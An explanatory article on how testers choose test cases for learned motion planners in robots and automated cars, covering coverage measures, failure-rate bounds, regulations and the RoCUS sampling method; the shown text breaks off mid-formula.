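# Choosing test cases that reveal how a learned motion planner behaves

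## What is a test case for a motion planner, and what makes a region interesting?

In robotics, a motion planner is a program that works out how to get a machine from where it is to where it should be without hitting anything. It takes in observations of the surroundings and a goal, and returns a path or a stream of motion commands. Engineers wrote planners by hand for decades, but many newer ones are neural networks trained on recorded examples or by trial and error in simulation. A *learned motion planner* will encounter far more situations on the road or in the workshop than anyone can test beforehand, so someone has to choose which situations to test.

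The planning problem is easiest to picture for a robot arm. Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, describe an arm's posture by the list of its joint values, so the posture of a seven-joint arm is a point in a seven-dimensional space. Obstacles become forbidden regions of that space, and a path is a line from the start point to the goal that avoids them. A trajectory also includes the speed at each moment. For a car, the path is where to drive, and the trajectory adds how fast.

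### Hand-written and learned planners

The reasons for a hand-written planner's motions are in its code. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen textbook planners for cars, each pairing a method for choosing the path with a method for choosing the motion along it. The one that did best in photorealistic simulation finds a path with hybrid A\*, which searches over positions and headings using short arcs the car can drive and checks the car's outline against obstacles. An optimiser then picks the controls for the next three seconds by minimising a cost function with terms for comfort, speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and leaving the drivable area. If this planner passes a parked car too closely, an engineer can look up the clearance margin and the weight on closeness, and change them.

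A learned planner gets its behaviour from training. Imitation learning fits a model to an expert's recorded state-action pairs, so that it learns how the actions relate to the states (*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, 2025). Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The planner tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely.

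Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, trained a small planner of each sort, and their imitation planner shows why reading the code does not help. It steers a point-sized robot across an arena full of obstacles. Its network takes the robot's position and sixteen distance readings, passes them through two hidden layers of 200 units each, and outputs one of 100 possible headings. The code that runs the network is a few lines of multiplication and addition, and it would be the same whether the robot drove well or badly. The network also has roughly 64,000 adjustable numbers, none of which stands for a rule such as "keep left". Yet when Zhou and colleagues collected runs in which the robot stayed close to the straight line to its goal, it mostly went left, and it still did when they repeated the sampling from many fresh starts. Because the network's architecture is symmetric, they attributed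 this bias to chance in the training data and the training run.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal methods can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

Look took UniAD, a driving model that learns everything from camera images to the final plan, and replaced only its planner with textbook ones, so that all of them worked from the same detected objects. In one scenario, a car stands still 20 m ahead. UniAD's own planner kept driving and hit it after four seconds, while the hybrid A\* planner went around it on the left. Over the 80 scenarios with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the hybrid A\* planner in 13. The textbook planners were not better in general, since seven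 of the sixteen scored below UniAD's planner overall, and the best of them did no better than it against cars that steer at the vehicle. Look found the learned planner's weakness with standing cars by running it, since nothing in its code points to it.

### Test cases, rollouts and what to measure

A *test case* is a full specification of a situation to run: the starting conditions, the surroundings and the actions of everyone else. "A car follows a truck round a bend on a motorway" is too vague to run. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) calls such a description a functional scenario. A logical scenario gives ranges for the quantities involved (speeds, gaps, the radius of the bend), and a concrete scenario fixes a value for each. Only concrete scenarios can be run, so "test case" means a concrete scenario from here on.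 One set of continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios.

According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), the specification ISO/PAS 21448 defines a test case as a scenario together with its pass/fail criteria. Keeping the criteria separate from the scenario helps when the aim is to understand a planner, because a tester can then score the same run for collisions, smoothness or anything else.

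A *rollout* is one run of the planner on a test case, together with the resulting trajectory. The test case fixes everything except what the planner under test will do, so the outcome is still open. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) makes the same point about concrete scenarios. Planners that use random numbers internally can produce a different rollout each time they run on the same test case.

In an open-loop test, the tester feeds the planner a recorded drive and compares each planned trajectory with what the human driver did next. The plans don't affect the recording. In a *closed-loop test*, the planner's actions change what it meets next, so if it brakes late, the next image shows the obstacle closer. Closed-loop tests matter especially for planners trained by imitation, because they let errors build up and open-loop tests don't. Guan, Liu and colleagues explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End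 Autonomous Driving* (2026) that a small error can carry the vehicle into a state that the expert's recordings hardly contain, where the next error is likely to be larger.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners differently. Of Look's sixteen textbook planners, the one whose open-loop plans were closest to the human driver's (0.735 m away on average) scored 34.9 out of 100 in closed-loop simulation. The hybrid A\* planner's plans were further from the human's, at 0.871 m, but it had the highest closed-loop score of the sixteen, 41.8.

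Situations also differ in how often they occur, and the *operating distribution* is the probability of each one in the place where the system will work. For automated vehicles, regulators and manufacturers also use the term operational design domain for the declared roads, weather and speeds for which the vehicle is built. The domain determines which situations count, and the operating distribution adds how common each one is. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. This is nearly useless to know about a car that will only ever drive in New York City, where a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards the car is much more useful to know about.

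To search for swerving, or to compare two swerves, a tester needs a number. A *behaviour function* is a formula that gives each rollout one number. Many of those in *RoCUS* have the form

b = (1/L) ∫ V(x) ds,

where L is the length of the trajectory and V is some quantity measured at each point x along it. If V is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, then b says how jerky the motion was on average. If V is the distance to the nearest obstacle, b is the average clearance. Others capture how fast the robot moves when near obstacles, or how easily an onlooker could guess where it is heading.

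The choice of formula can hide dangerous behaviour. A robot that crosses an otherwise empty hall and passes one person at a distance of five centimetres has an excellent average clearance. The miss distance, which is the closest approach over the whole run, would reveal the near-collision, and Corso and colleagues mention it as a common measure for collision avoidance.

Zhou and colleagues also separate intentional behaviours, which the planner's objective rewards directly, from emergent ones, which nobody specified. For example, an arm whose reward depends only on its distance from the target may move smoothly towards some targets and jerkily towards others. The designers specified neither kind of motion, so they cannot tell from the arm's score on the training objective which kind it produces.

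*Black-box testing* uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Large networks are too complex in this sense, so they count as black boxes even when the tester has all the weights. Black-box tests can find failures, and confidence grows as more tests find none, but with infinitely many possible test cases, no finite number of runs proves that there are no failures.

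### A crosswalk example

A worked example helps to check what each method of choosing tests gets right. A car is travelling at speed v, in metres per second, when a pedestrian appears on a crosswalk at distance d, in metres. The car reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². During the reaction time it covers 0.5v metres, and braking to a halt takes another v²/(2 × 6), so

stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/12.

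At 10 m/s (36 km/h) this is 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m. The quadratic term quadruples when the speed doubles, so at 20 m/s the car needs 43.3 m.

A test case is a pair of values for v and d. The behaviour function is the clearance, d minus the stopping distance, and a negative clearance means that the car hits the pedestrian. Suppose that in the operating distribution d is normal with mean 40 m and standard deviation 8 m. (This allows negative distances, but they lie more than five standard deviations below the mean and make no practical difference.) At 10 m/s the average clearance is then 26.7 m.

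The tester does not know the stopping formula. The tester can only choose v and d, run a simulation, and observe the clearance. The formula lets the reader work out the right answer and see how close each method comes to it. A real planner would depend on hundreds of other quantities, and its clearance would not follow a short formula.

### Regions of interest

A *region of interest* is a set of test cases that a tester singles out for any of three reasons.

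A region can be interesting because of the conditions that define it. A tester can write down "every situation with a stopped school bus" before running anything, and the region stays the same whichever planner is in the car. Testers usually choose such a region because of something they know independently of the planner, in this case that children may step out and that the law has a special rule for stopped school buses. Learned planners do not have traffic regulations written into their training objective, as *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out, so testers have to check whether the planner follows that rule.

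A region can also be defined by behaviour. "Every situation in which the arm moves jerkily" is a clear region, but nobody can list its members in advance, because membership depends on the rollout. The region is also specific to one planner, since retraining the network may change which situations produce jerky motion.

A region can also be interesting because behaviour changes sharply there, so that a small shift in the situation turns a stop into a collision. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s might stop a few centimetres short of a pedestrian who appears 13.4 m ahead, but hit one who appears at 13.2 m. Finding such a region takes two neighbouring rollouts with different outcomes. These regions are hard to predict for robot arms. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues warn that a small change in the workspace can greatly alter the space of joint values, producing one that the training data never contained.

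The three can overlap, and finding an overlap is often useful. If most of the jerky situations have a target on the far left, the tester has linked a region of behaviour to a region of conditions, which an engineer can act on.

### Three tasks, and one that they leave out

Corso and colleagues describe black-box safety testing using a requirement ψ, such as "the car never touches a pedestrian", and a sequence of disturbances x. A disturbance is anything in the environment that can vary and upset the system, such as sensor noise, weather or the actions of other road users. Running the system under x produces a history f(x), which either satisfies ψ or does not. The sequence x has probability p(x). They distinguish three tasks.

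- *Falsification* is the search for any x such that f(x) violates ψ.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the x with the highest p(x) among all those that violate ψ.
- *Failure probability estimation* computes the chance that f(x) violates ψ when x follows p.

On the crosswalk at 10 m/s, a pedestrian who appears at 2 m is enough to complete the falsification task. But this failure is of almost no use, since 2 m is almost five standard deviations below the mean and no planner could stop in that distance. The most likely failure lies just under 13.3 m, because the normal curve rises until it reaches the mean at 40 m. It is the peak of the *failure distribution*, which is the operating distribution restricted to the cases that end in failure. The failure probability is the area under the normal curve to the left of 13.3 m, which is less than one in a thousand. An engineer looking for bugs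 may be content with a single failure like the one at 2 m, whereas a regulator deciding on approval needs the failure probability.

All three tasks concern failure. They don't cover how the planner typically behaves, though at 10 m/s more than 999 in a thousand encounters on this crosswalk end with the car stopped and the pedestrian unhurt. Zhou and colleagues argue that test cases representative of a robot's use are at least as important as extreme ones, because people who work with the robot need a correct picture of what it normally does.

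Falsification can cover this only for behaviours that someone has already thought to limit, with a requirement such as "jerk stays below some limit". Even then, the search returns violations, possibly very unusual ones, and doesn't show how the planner behaves in an ordinary run. The imitation planner's leftward habit would have broken no requirement that anyone was likely to write. It appeared in runs that Zhou and colleagues had selected for a different measure, the deviation from a straight line.

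The same runs showed the robot passing very close to obstacles. This was traced to the demonstrations, whose paths a smoothing step had pulled tight around every corner. A close pass is not a failure in simulation, where the robot moves exactly as commanded, but it could easily become one on hardware with imprecise motors.

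## How much of the operating space can tests cover?

On the crosswalk, only speed and distance vary. A tester who tries ten values of each needs 100 runs and can plot the results on one sheet of paper. A real street adds other parameters, such as the pedestrian's walking speed and direction, the friction of the road, the light, the rain, a parked van that hides the kerb, and a car close behind. Ten parameters at ten values each make 10¹⁰ combinations, which would take about 317 years to test at one second per run.

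One second per run is optimistic. Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, needed 20 to 25 seconds of computing for a 30-second scenario in the driving simulator CARLA, even with the graphics switched off. Testers can run many simulators at once, and a million of them would finish 10¹⁰ one-second runs in under three hours. But each additional parameter with ten values multiplies the number of runs by ten, so six more parameters would bring the total time back to 317 years, even with a million simulators.

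This count assumes the pedestrian sets off and keeps going. Suppose instead that every half-second the pedestrian can carry on, stop, turn left, turn right or turn back. Ten seconds contain 20 choices, which makes 5²⁰ possible walks, or about 95 trillion. Two pedestrians have 5⁴⁰ possible combinations of walks, or about 9 × 10²⁷. A tester can dismiss most of these as absurd zigzags, but it is ordinary for a person to step out, hesitate and go back. The number of possibilities grows in the same way for an arm that hands parts to a worker, because the worker can also do something different at every moment.

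A grid also skips everything between its values. At 10 m/s, the car in the example hits a pedestrian who appears at 10 m and stops for one at 15 m, but a grid with 5 m steps cannot show that the outcome changes at 13.3 m. Under the braking formula, the outcome changes only once, so a car that stops for a pedestrian at 15 m also stops at every greater distance. A learned planner has no such guarantee, and may stop at 15 m and 20 m but fail to stop at 17 m.

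### Covering every pair of conditions

Software testers face the same explosion, and one of their answers is to stop asking for every combination. If most failures need only two or three conditions to coincide, it is enough to run every pair or triple of values at least once. A *covering array* is a list of tests that does this. With three parameters that have two values each there are eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

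| Test | Road | Light | Who crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | pedestrian |
| 2 | dry | night | cyclist |
| 3 | wet | day | cyclist |
| 4 | wet | night | pedestrian |

The saving comes from covering three pairs in each test. The first test, for example, covers dry with day, dry with pedestrian, and day with pedestrian. The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten parameters of ten values each, any two parameters have 100 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of those pairs, so an array needs at least 100 tests. An array with 121 tests is easy to build.

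Let two counters, a and b, each run from 0 to 10, which gives 121 tests. Number the parameters i = 0 to 9, and in each test give parameter i the value

(a + i·b) mod 11,

the remainder after dividing by 11. Now take any two parameters and any values for them. Because 11 is prime, the difference between the two values fixes b, and then a follows, so exactly one test contains that pair. Each parameter has eleven values in this scheme instead of ten. Wherever the surplus value turns up, the tester can put any of the real ten in its place without losing a pair. At one second per run, two minutes of testing now exercise all 4,500 pairs.

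Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 tests. Adding a third counter c and using the formula (a + i·b + i²·c) mod 11 produces an array of 1,331 tests.

The four tests in the table include no wet night with a cyclist, so a planner that fails only in that case passes all of them. In the larger array, any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 tests can cover at most 121 of them. The tests therefore miss a failure that needs one particular speed, distance and kind of light about seven times in eight. The 1,331-test array contains every triple but only about 13% of the combinations of any four parameters. Each pair or triple may also occur only once, with whatever values the other parameters have in that test. A covering array also doesn't represent how events unfold over time, unless the tester includes the pedestrian's hesitation as a parameter.

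These limits apply to most current practice. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), engineers usually collect coverage arguments for one factor at a time, or for interactions of two or three factors.

### What a clean record proves

A covering array shows which conditions a planner has been tested in, but not its failure rate. To estimate that rate, a tester can draw test cases at random from the operating distribution and count the failures. Often there are none, and the tester then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

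Suppose that the planner fails on a random test case with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, a tester who runs 300 tests without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

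On the crosswalk at 10 m/s, the true failure probability is about 0.043%. A tester who runs 1,000 random encounters has a 65% chance of seeing no collisions, and can then correctly claim a failure rate below 0.3%, though that bound is about seven times the true rate.

The derivation does not use the number of parameters, so the bound is the same for two parameters as for two thousand, just as the size of a country hardly affects how many people a pollster has to ask. The rule does require independent tests drawn from the operating distribution. The 121 tests of the covering array break the second condition, because they include a pedestrian at 5 m as often as one at 40 m. Weighting the tests can correct for this, within limits. The planner must also stay the same, so the count restarts from zero after retraining.

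In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out what this means for cars. American roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, its maker would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Fleets have since grown and much of the driving has moved into simulators, but the same arithmetic still applies and is the main reason testers choose their cases instead of simply driving.

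### Bins, and what 100% means

*Coverage* is the share of a defined set of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a test set has exercised. The simplest measures cut each parameter into intervals or fixed values, called bins, and count how many bins the tests have touched. Shekar and Arab do this for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, using five parameters: the car's speed in 7 bins, the other person's speed in 5, the angle of approach in 8, the initial distance in 9 and the time of appearance in 6. Their Scenario Coverage Index is

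SCI = Σⱼ wⱼ · N_tested(pⱼ) / N_bins(pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the j-th parameter, N_bins is how many bins it has, N_tested is how many of these contain at least one test, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. With equal weights, the index is the average of the five shares.

After 1,024 runs, the tests had covered every bin of all five parameters, so the index was 1.0. Shekar and Arab describe this as 100% coverage of the parameter space and as "comprehensive exploration". But the bins can be combined in 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 ways, and 1,024 runs can have reached at most 6.8% of these combinations. Nine runs could have produced the same score, because no parameter has more than nine bins and each run covers one bin of every parameter.

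Shekar and Arab also computed the share of high-risk combinations (such as high speed with little time to react) that they had tested, which was 87%. They had therefore not tested 13% of the combinations they had marked as critical, even though their first figure was 100% coverage.

The index also depends on which parameters someone thought to list. In some runs in low light and rain, the simulated car detected pedestrians late and then braked sharply or swerved at the last moment. Neither light nor rain is among the five parameters, so the index would have been 1.0 even if every run had taken place in dry daylight. Simulation has a related limitation, according to guidance from the University of York. It can show that a system copes with triggering conditions engineers already know of, but it is less suited to arguing that the system will withstand unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles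 remain necessary.

Coverage also doesn't depend on the results. This study tested CARLA's built-in autopilot, which follows hand-written rules. The autopilot collided in 127 of the 1,024 runs, but the coverage index would have been the same if it had collided in none of them or all of them.

A full score does rule out a plain oversight, such as a test set in which the car never exceeds 35 km/h. Scenarios that experts wrote by hand scored 0.68 and those from fixed templates scored 0.82, so both left some bins empty. A tester can see at once which ones to fill.

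### Cells, scene graphs and traces

A stricter measure counts combinations of bins, or cells. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, use cells to define a minimum scenario set, the smallest set of tests that meets four conditions:

- every cell that the tester has decided to track contains a given number of tests;
- there are tests at the edges of the bins, where feasible;
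- every pair (or triple) of values of the influential parameters occurs, as in a covering array;
- every malfunction that the hazard analysis has identified gets its own tests.

Finding the smallest such set is a hard combinatorial problem, so they build a good one greedily. They place tests at the edges first, then add a covering array, then tests for malfunctions that also fill empty cells, and finally random tests until the estimates are precise enough.

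They also give the number of tests per cell. For the measured success rate in a cell to lie within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, the cell needs

n ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

independent tests. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence this is 738 tests, and a grid like Shekar and Arab's, with its 15,120 cells, would need 11 million. Even that is too few for the claim as Arab and colleagues word it, which is about every cell at once. The formula covers one cell at a time. To make the guarantee hold for all 15,120 together, a tester has to divide δ among them, and the number rises to about 2,660 per cell, or 40 million tests in all.

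Their own case study is much smaller. A truck blocks the road at a T-junction, and the car has to brake, dodge or drift around it. They ran one simulation in each of 1,165 feasible cells of speed and time to collision, all on a dry road, and report 100% coverage of the parameter space. They varied friction only in two further sweeps, one with the time to collision held at one second and one with the speed held at 50 km/h, so the 100% covers only speed and time to collision. The fine grid was still useful, because with only 25 simulations the line between avoidable and unavoidable crashes was off by up to half a second, which is about 7 m at 50 km/h.

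Bins work best with a fixed list of parameters, but in traffic the number of speeds to record changes with the number of cars. Mühlenstädt and Bause address this by turning each moment of traffic into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point represents a road user and records its lane, position, speed and type. A line between two points records that one leads or follows the other, that they travel the same way in different lanes, or that they travel in opposite directions. The program connects a road user to a leading or oncoming vehicle up to 100 m ahead, but to an oncoming vehicle only up to 10 m behind, since that vehicle has already passed. It also leaves out redundant lines, so in a queue of three cars the last connects to the first only through the middle one.

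The tester then draws small graphs of typical situations, such as two cars in one lane with a third in the lane beside them, and a matching algorithm searches for them inside the larger graphs. The result is the percentage of points in the traffic that these situations account for. Mühlenstädt and Bause applied this to recorded driving and to CARLA. They also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that a scene far from all the others stands out as unusual without anyone having drawn it in advance. The method handles any number of road users, but most of their work concerns single moments, which do not show whether the car in front is about to brake.

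Nobody set the parameters of recorded drives, so someone has to work out afterwards what they contain. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist of 95 conflict types, from running off the road to turning across another car's path, taken from a large American study of human drivers in instrumented cars. People labelled a small number of ten-second scenes. A large vision-language model, which takes in images and text, learned from their labels and labelled many more. A small network then learned to predict those labels from features that the car's perception software had already computed, so checking a new drive takes very little computation.

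Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that the small network inherits any mistakes in the larger model's labels. The checklist is also limited, because it describes how human drivers get into trouble. A learned planner might brake for shadows, for example, a fault that a study of human drivers would have had little reason to list.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, deal with simulators that generate the scene as the planner drives through it. Many of these are world models, neural networks that predict how the surroundings will look and move next. A tester may ask one for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get cars in daylight. Cui and colleagues therefore keep three sets apart: the bins that the tester requested, the bins that occurred in the runs, and the valid bins, which have at least one run behind them that is plausible, is not a duplicate and is free of simulator glitches.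 Their main measure is

C_valid = (requested bins with valid evidence) / (requested bins).

They count pairs as well as single bins, because driving failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour. In a trial with UniAD and a second learned driving model, VAD, they made 360 requests, of which the simulator delivered 304 fully and 56 only partly. Counting requests instead of full deliveries would have overstated the evidence by almost a fifth.

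Cui and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop testing. The tester stops if, in the most recent runs, coverage has almost stopped growing, hardly any new kinds of failure have appeared, and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small, provided that glitches are rare and no required bin is empty. One weakness is that the tester sets all the thresholds. A more serious one is that new failures can stop appearing because the simulator keeps producing the same kinds of scene, even if the planner still has many failures left to find.

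### Sifakis's objection

All of these measures give a percentage of items that a person has listed. Joseph Sifakis thinks this is not good enough. He shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, which proves properties of a system by examining all the states it can be in. In October 2026 he explained his objection in an interview with the business outlet Yicai, 肖's *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (2026) ("In conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis").

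He argues that engineers who test any system need a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. The theory is mature for conventional software, but nobody has established such a criterion for automated vehicles, so he sees no scientific basis for asserting that a robotaxi is safe. He was especially dismissive of American companies that advertise 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He said such a number is meaningless unless the company relates the simulated miles to real ones and states the weather, the roads and the configuration of the vehicle.

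*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which Sifakis wrote with Li, Yan and Zhang, makes a similar complaint about research. It describes a huge but fragmented literature, driven by an urgency to reach some conclusion, with no agreed basis for comparing testing methods.

Sifakis has a stake in the matter. Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Cao Cao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from about a hundred cars to 100,000 by 2030. The company intends to verify driving piece by piece, starting with where cars stop to let passengers in and out, and he told 肖 that this was the right place to start. By his count a car performs about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, and engineers can verify each of them separately, but then they have to verify the combinations, which is harder. (Sequences of just three manoeuvres already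 number 15³, or 3,375.)

The comparison with conventional software is partly unfair, because test coverage doesn't prove that software safe either. A typical criterion is that the tests execute every line of code, and a program can meet it and still fail. For example, a line that divides by x − 7 works in every test where x is not 7. Full coverage shows only that every part of the program was tried. But Sifakis is right that the mature theory does not carry over to learned planners. Every line of a learned planner's code runs on every drive, so one short drive achieves complete line coverage and reveals almost nothing.

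Sifakis's claim that nothing can be asserted without a coverage criterion is too strong. The best reply is the rule of three, which needs no list of dangerous situations. If a company's cars have driven 275 million real miles in a city without a death, the company has scientific evidence about those cars in that city, even if nobody anticipated many of the situations they met, because those situations came up in the sample about as often as they do in everyday driving.

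The reply does not justify relying on the simulated miles, however. Driving 10 billion simulated miles without an accident would suggest an accident rate below 0.3 per billion miles, about 36 times lower than the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. This estimate holds only if the simulated miles are a random sample of real ones and the simulator behaves like the road, and Sifakis accuses the companies of not showing that link between simulation and reality. The reply also does little to help anyone who has to decide whether to release a new or retrained planner before it has driven millions of miles, so those decisions still depend on chosen tests.

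### What the UN and Chinese rules require

Regulators have required coverage without setting a criterion for it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. One of the texts, UN Regulation 185, governs vehicle approval in countries that have signed a 1958 agreement on the subject. It is not yet binding. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

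*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a page by Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, quotes the regulation's paragraphs relevant to choosing tests. A manufacturer must describe how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including some in which the system must fall back to a safe state, and how it explores the parameter space. It must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operational design domain] coverage". Assessors then check whether simulation, test-track and road results together cover enough to support the manufacturer's safety claims. They can measure coverage by the scenarios tested and by the driving skills the vehicle demonstrated in them.

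Foretellix adds that under the regulation miles driven are not evidence, but none of the paragraphs it quotes rules them out. The paragraphs require "reasonable" coverage and leave the manufacturer to propose what to measure and how much is enough. A company could offer an index like Shekar and Arab's with a target of 1.0, and the assessor would have to notice that nine runs can reach it. Japan's delegate, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules, described them similarly in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. He explained that they rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring after release.

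A draft guidance document explains how to apply the paragraphs, without adding obligations. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed wording for the paragraph on combined coverage. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and by how these depend on one another. None of the four is enough alone, according to a footnote. This would be a reason not to rely on an index that measures parameters one by one.

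Another of the Commission's proposals encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and to justify how many they used. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it also drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size. A third proposal allows assessors to run their own confirmatory tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. These tests are a useful check on a manufacturer that has tuned its planner to its own scenarios.

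Manufacturers can turn to the international standard ISO 34505 for detail that the UN text leaves open. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard's scope includes criteria for evaluating test cases, such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, as well as methods for assembling a prioritised set.

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which covers cars, buses and lorries. It came out in August 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. At a UN session in January, China's delegate said that the national rules build on the draft of the UN's global technical regulation, the companion to Regulation 185, and add further and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Sifakis prefers this approach to the American one, in which manufacturers choose which mileage figures to publish. He expects rules with compliance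 tests to slow the technology at first but to be an advantage in the long run.

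## How can likely situations that show a chosen behaviour be found?

Zhou and colleagues explain why testers can get the wrong idea of when a car swerves if they run it in many random situations and look only at the rollouts with the most swerving. Suppose that a farm animal on the road makes the car swerve most, a pedestrian makes it swerve less and a dangling branch less still, and that farm animals are rare. A small batch of runs may contain the pedestrian and the branch but no animal. In a huge batch, the top rollouts all involve farm animals, so the testers overlook the pedestrian and the branch.

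RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling) draws test cases at random, weighting each by how often it occurs in the operating distribution multiplied by how strongly the planner shows the chosen behaviour in it. A sample can therefore include both common situations with moderate swerving and rare ones with violent swerving.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to design a planner's objective with a crash in 2018, the first in which an automated car killed a pedestrian. The company responsible had reportedly been working to make the ride smoother before the crash. Designers who trade comfort against safety cannot foresee every effect on the car, so they also need to see how it behaves in ordinary situations.

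### Bayes-TrEx, the source of the idea

RoCUS grew out of work on image classifiers. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find pictures for which a classifier gives a chosen confidence, for example 50% corgi and 50% loaf of bread. It searches among pictures that are likely under a stated distribution, because altering a picture's pixels until the classifier is evenly split usually produces an unrealistic picture. Booth and colleagues defined the distribution by hand for scenes of simple solids, and used neural networks trained to generate new images to define it for handwritten digits and clothing.

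The sampler found faults that the usual test images did not show. One classifier was 97.1% confident that a scene made up only of cylinders and cubes contained a sphere. When Booth and colleagues removed one small red cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1%. The 15,000 test images contained no case in which this classifier confidently detected two cylinders that were not there, but the sampler produced several. The 10,000 digit test images included ambiguous examples for 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, and the sampler found examples for 38.

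The sampler hardly ever returned an ambiguous digit when it used a generator that draws sharp, realistic ones. Either the sampler was failing or the classifier was rarely unsure about sharp digits. To find out which, Booth and colleagues deliberately trained a second classifier to be unsure between each digit and the next. The sampler then found ambiguous digits for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the first classifier was rarely unsure. A tester could do the same with a planner by building in a known fault and checking that the sampler finds it.

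### Combining likelihood and behaviour

Let t be a test case, p(t) its probability under the operating distribution, and b(t) the value of the behaviour function when the planner runs on t. For now the planner is deterministic, so each t has one rollout and one value of b. The tester wants cases in which b equals a target b\*, such as a clearance of zero.

Drawing cases from p(t) and keeping only those where b(t) = b\* is impractical, because b varies continuously and a random case practically never hits the target exactly. A search that moves from case to case does no better, because every case that misses the target has probability zero, however close it comes.

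RoCUS therefore treats b as if someone had measured it with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and asks for cases in which the *measured* value is b\*. Each test case then has the weight

w(t) = p(t) · exp(−(b(t) − b\*)² / 2σ²).

The first factor favours common cases, and the second favours cases whose behaviour is near the target. The relaxation comes from Bayes-TrEx. In Bayesian terms, p(t) is the prior, the second factor is the likelihood, and the sampled distribution is the posterior, although Zhou (2023) says in his doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, that RoCUS uses these words "quite liberally". The tester chooses the target behaviour instead of observing it.

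The width σ sets the balance between showing the chosen behaviour and keeping the situation likely. With a tiny σ, only the behaviour counts and the search has little to guide it, while a huge σ gives samples from the operating distribution again. Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05 in all their experiments, which is reasonable for a confidence that always lies between 0 and 1. A robot's jerk and its clearance have different units and ranges, so no single σ suits both.

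Zhou and colleagues have the tester choose a share α instead, and derive σ from it. A uniform distribution with standard deviation σ stretches √3σ to either side of its centre. They choose σ so that a share α of ordinary test cases has a behaviour value within that distance of the target:

P(b\* − √3σ ≤ b ≤ b\* + √3σ) = α.

With α = 0.01, sampling is then roughly like keeping the 1% of cases that come closest to the target, except that the normal curve falls off gradually instead of cutting off abruptly. Changing the unit from metres to centimetres multiplies b, b\* and σ by 100 but does not affect which cases are sampled. The formula also works when the planner never reaches the target, because σ grows until the band contains enough cases.

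This is the *matching* mode. In *maximal* mode, the tester wants b as large as possible, so there is no finite target. RoCUS first subtracts the mean of b and divides by its standard deviation, which gives b₀. It then squeezes b₀ into the range from 0 to 1,

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−b₀)),

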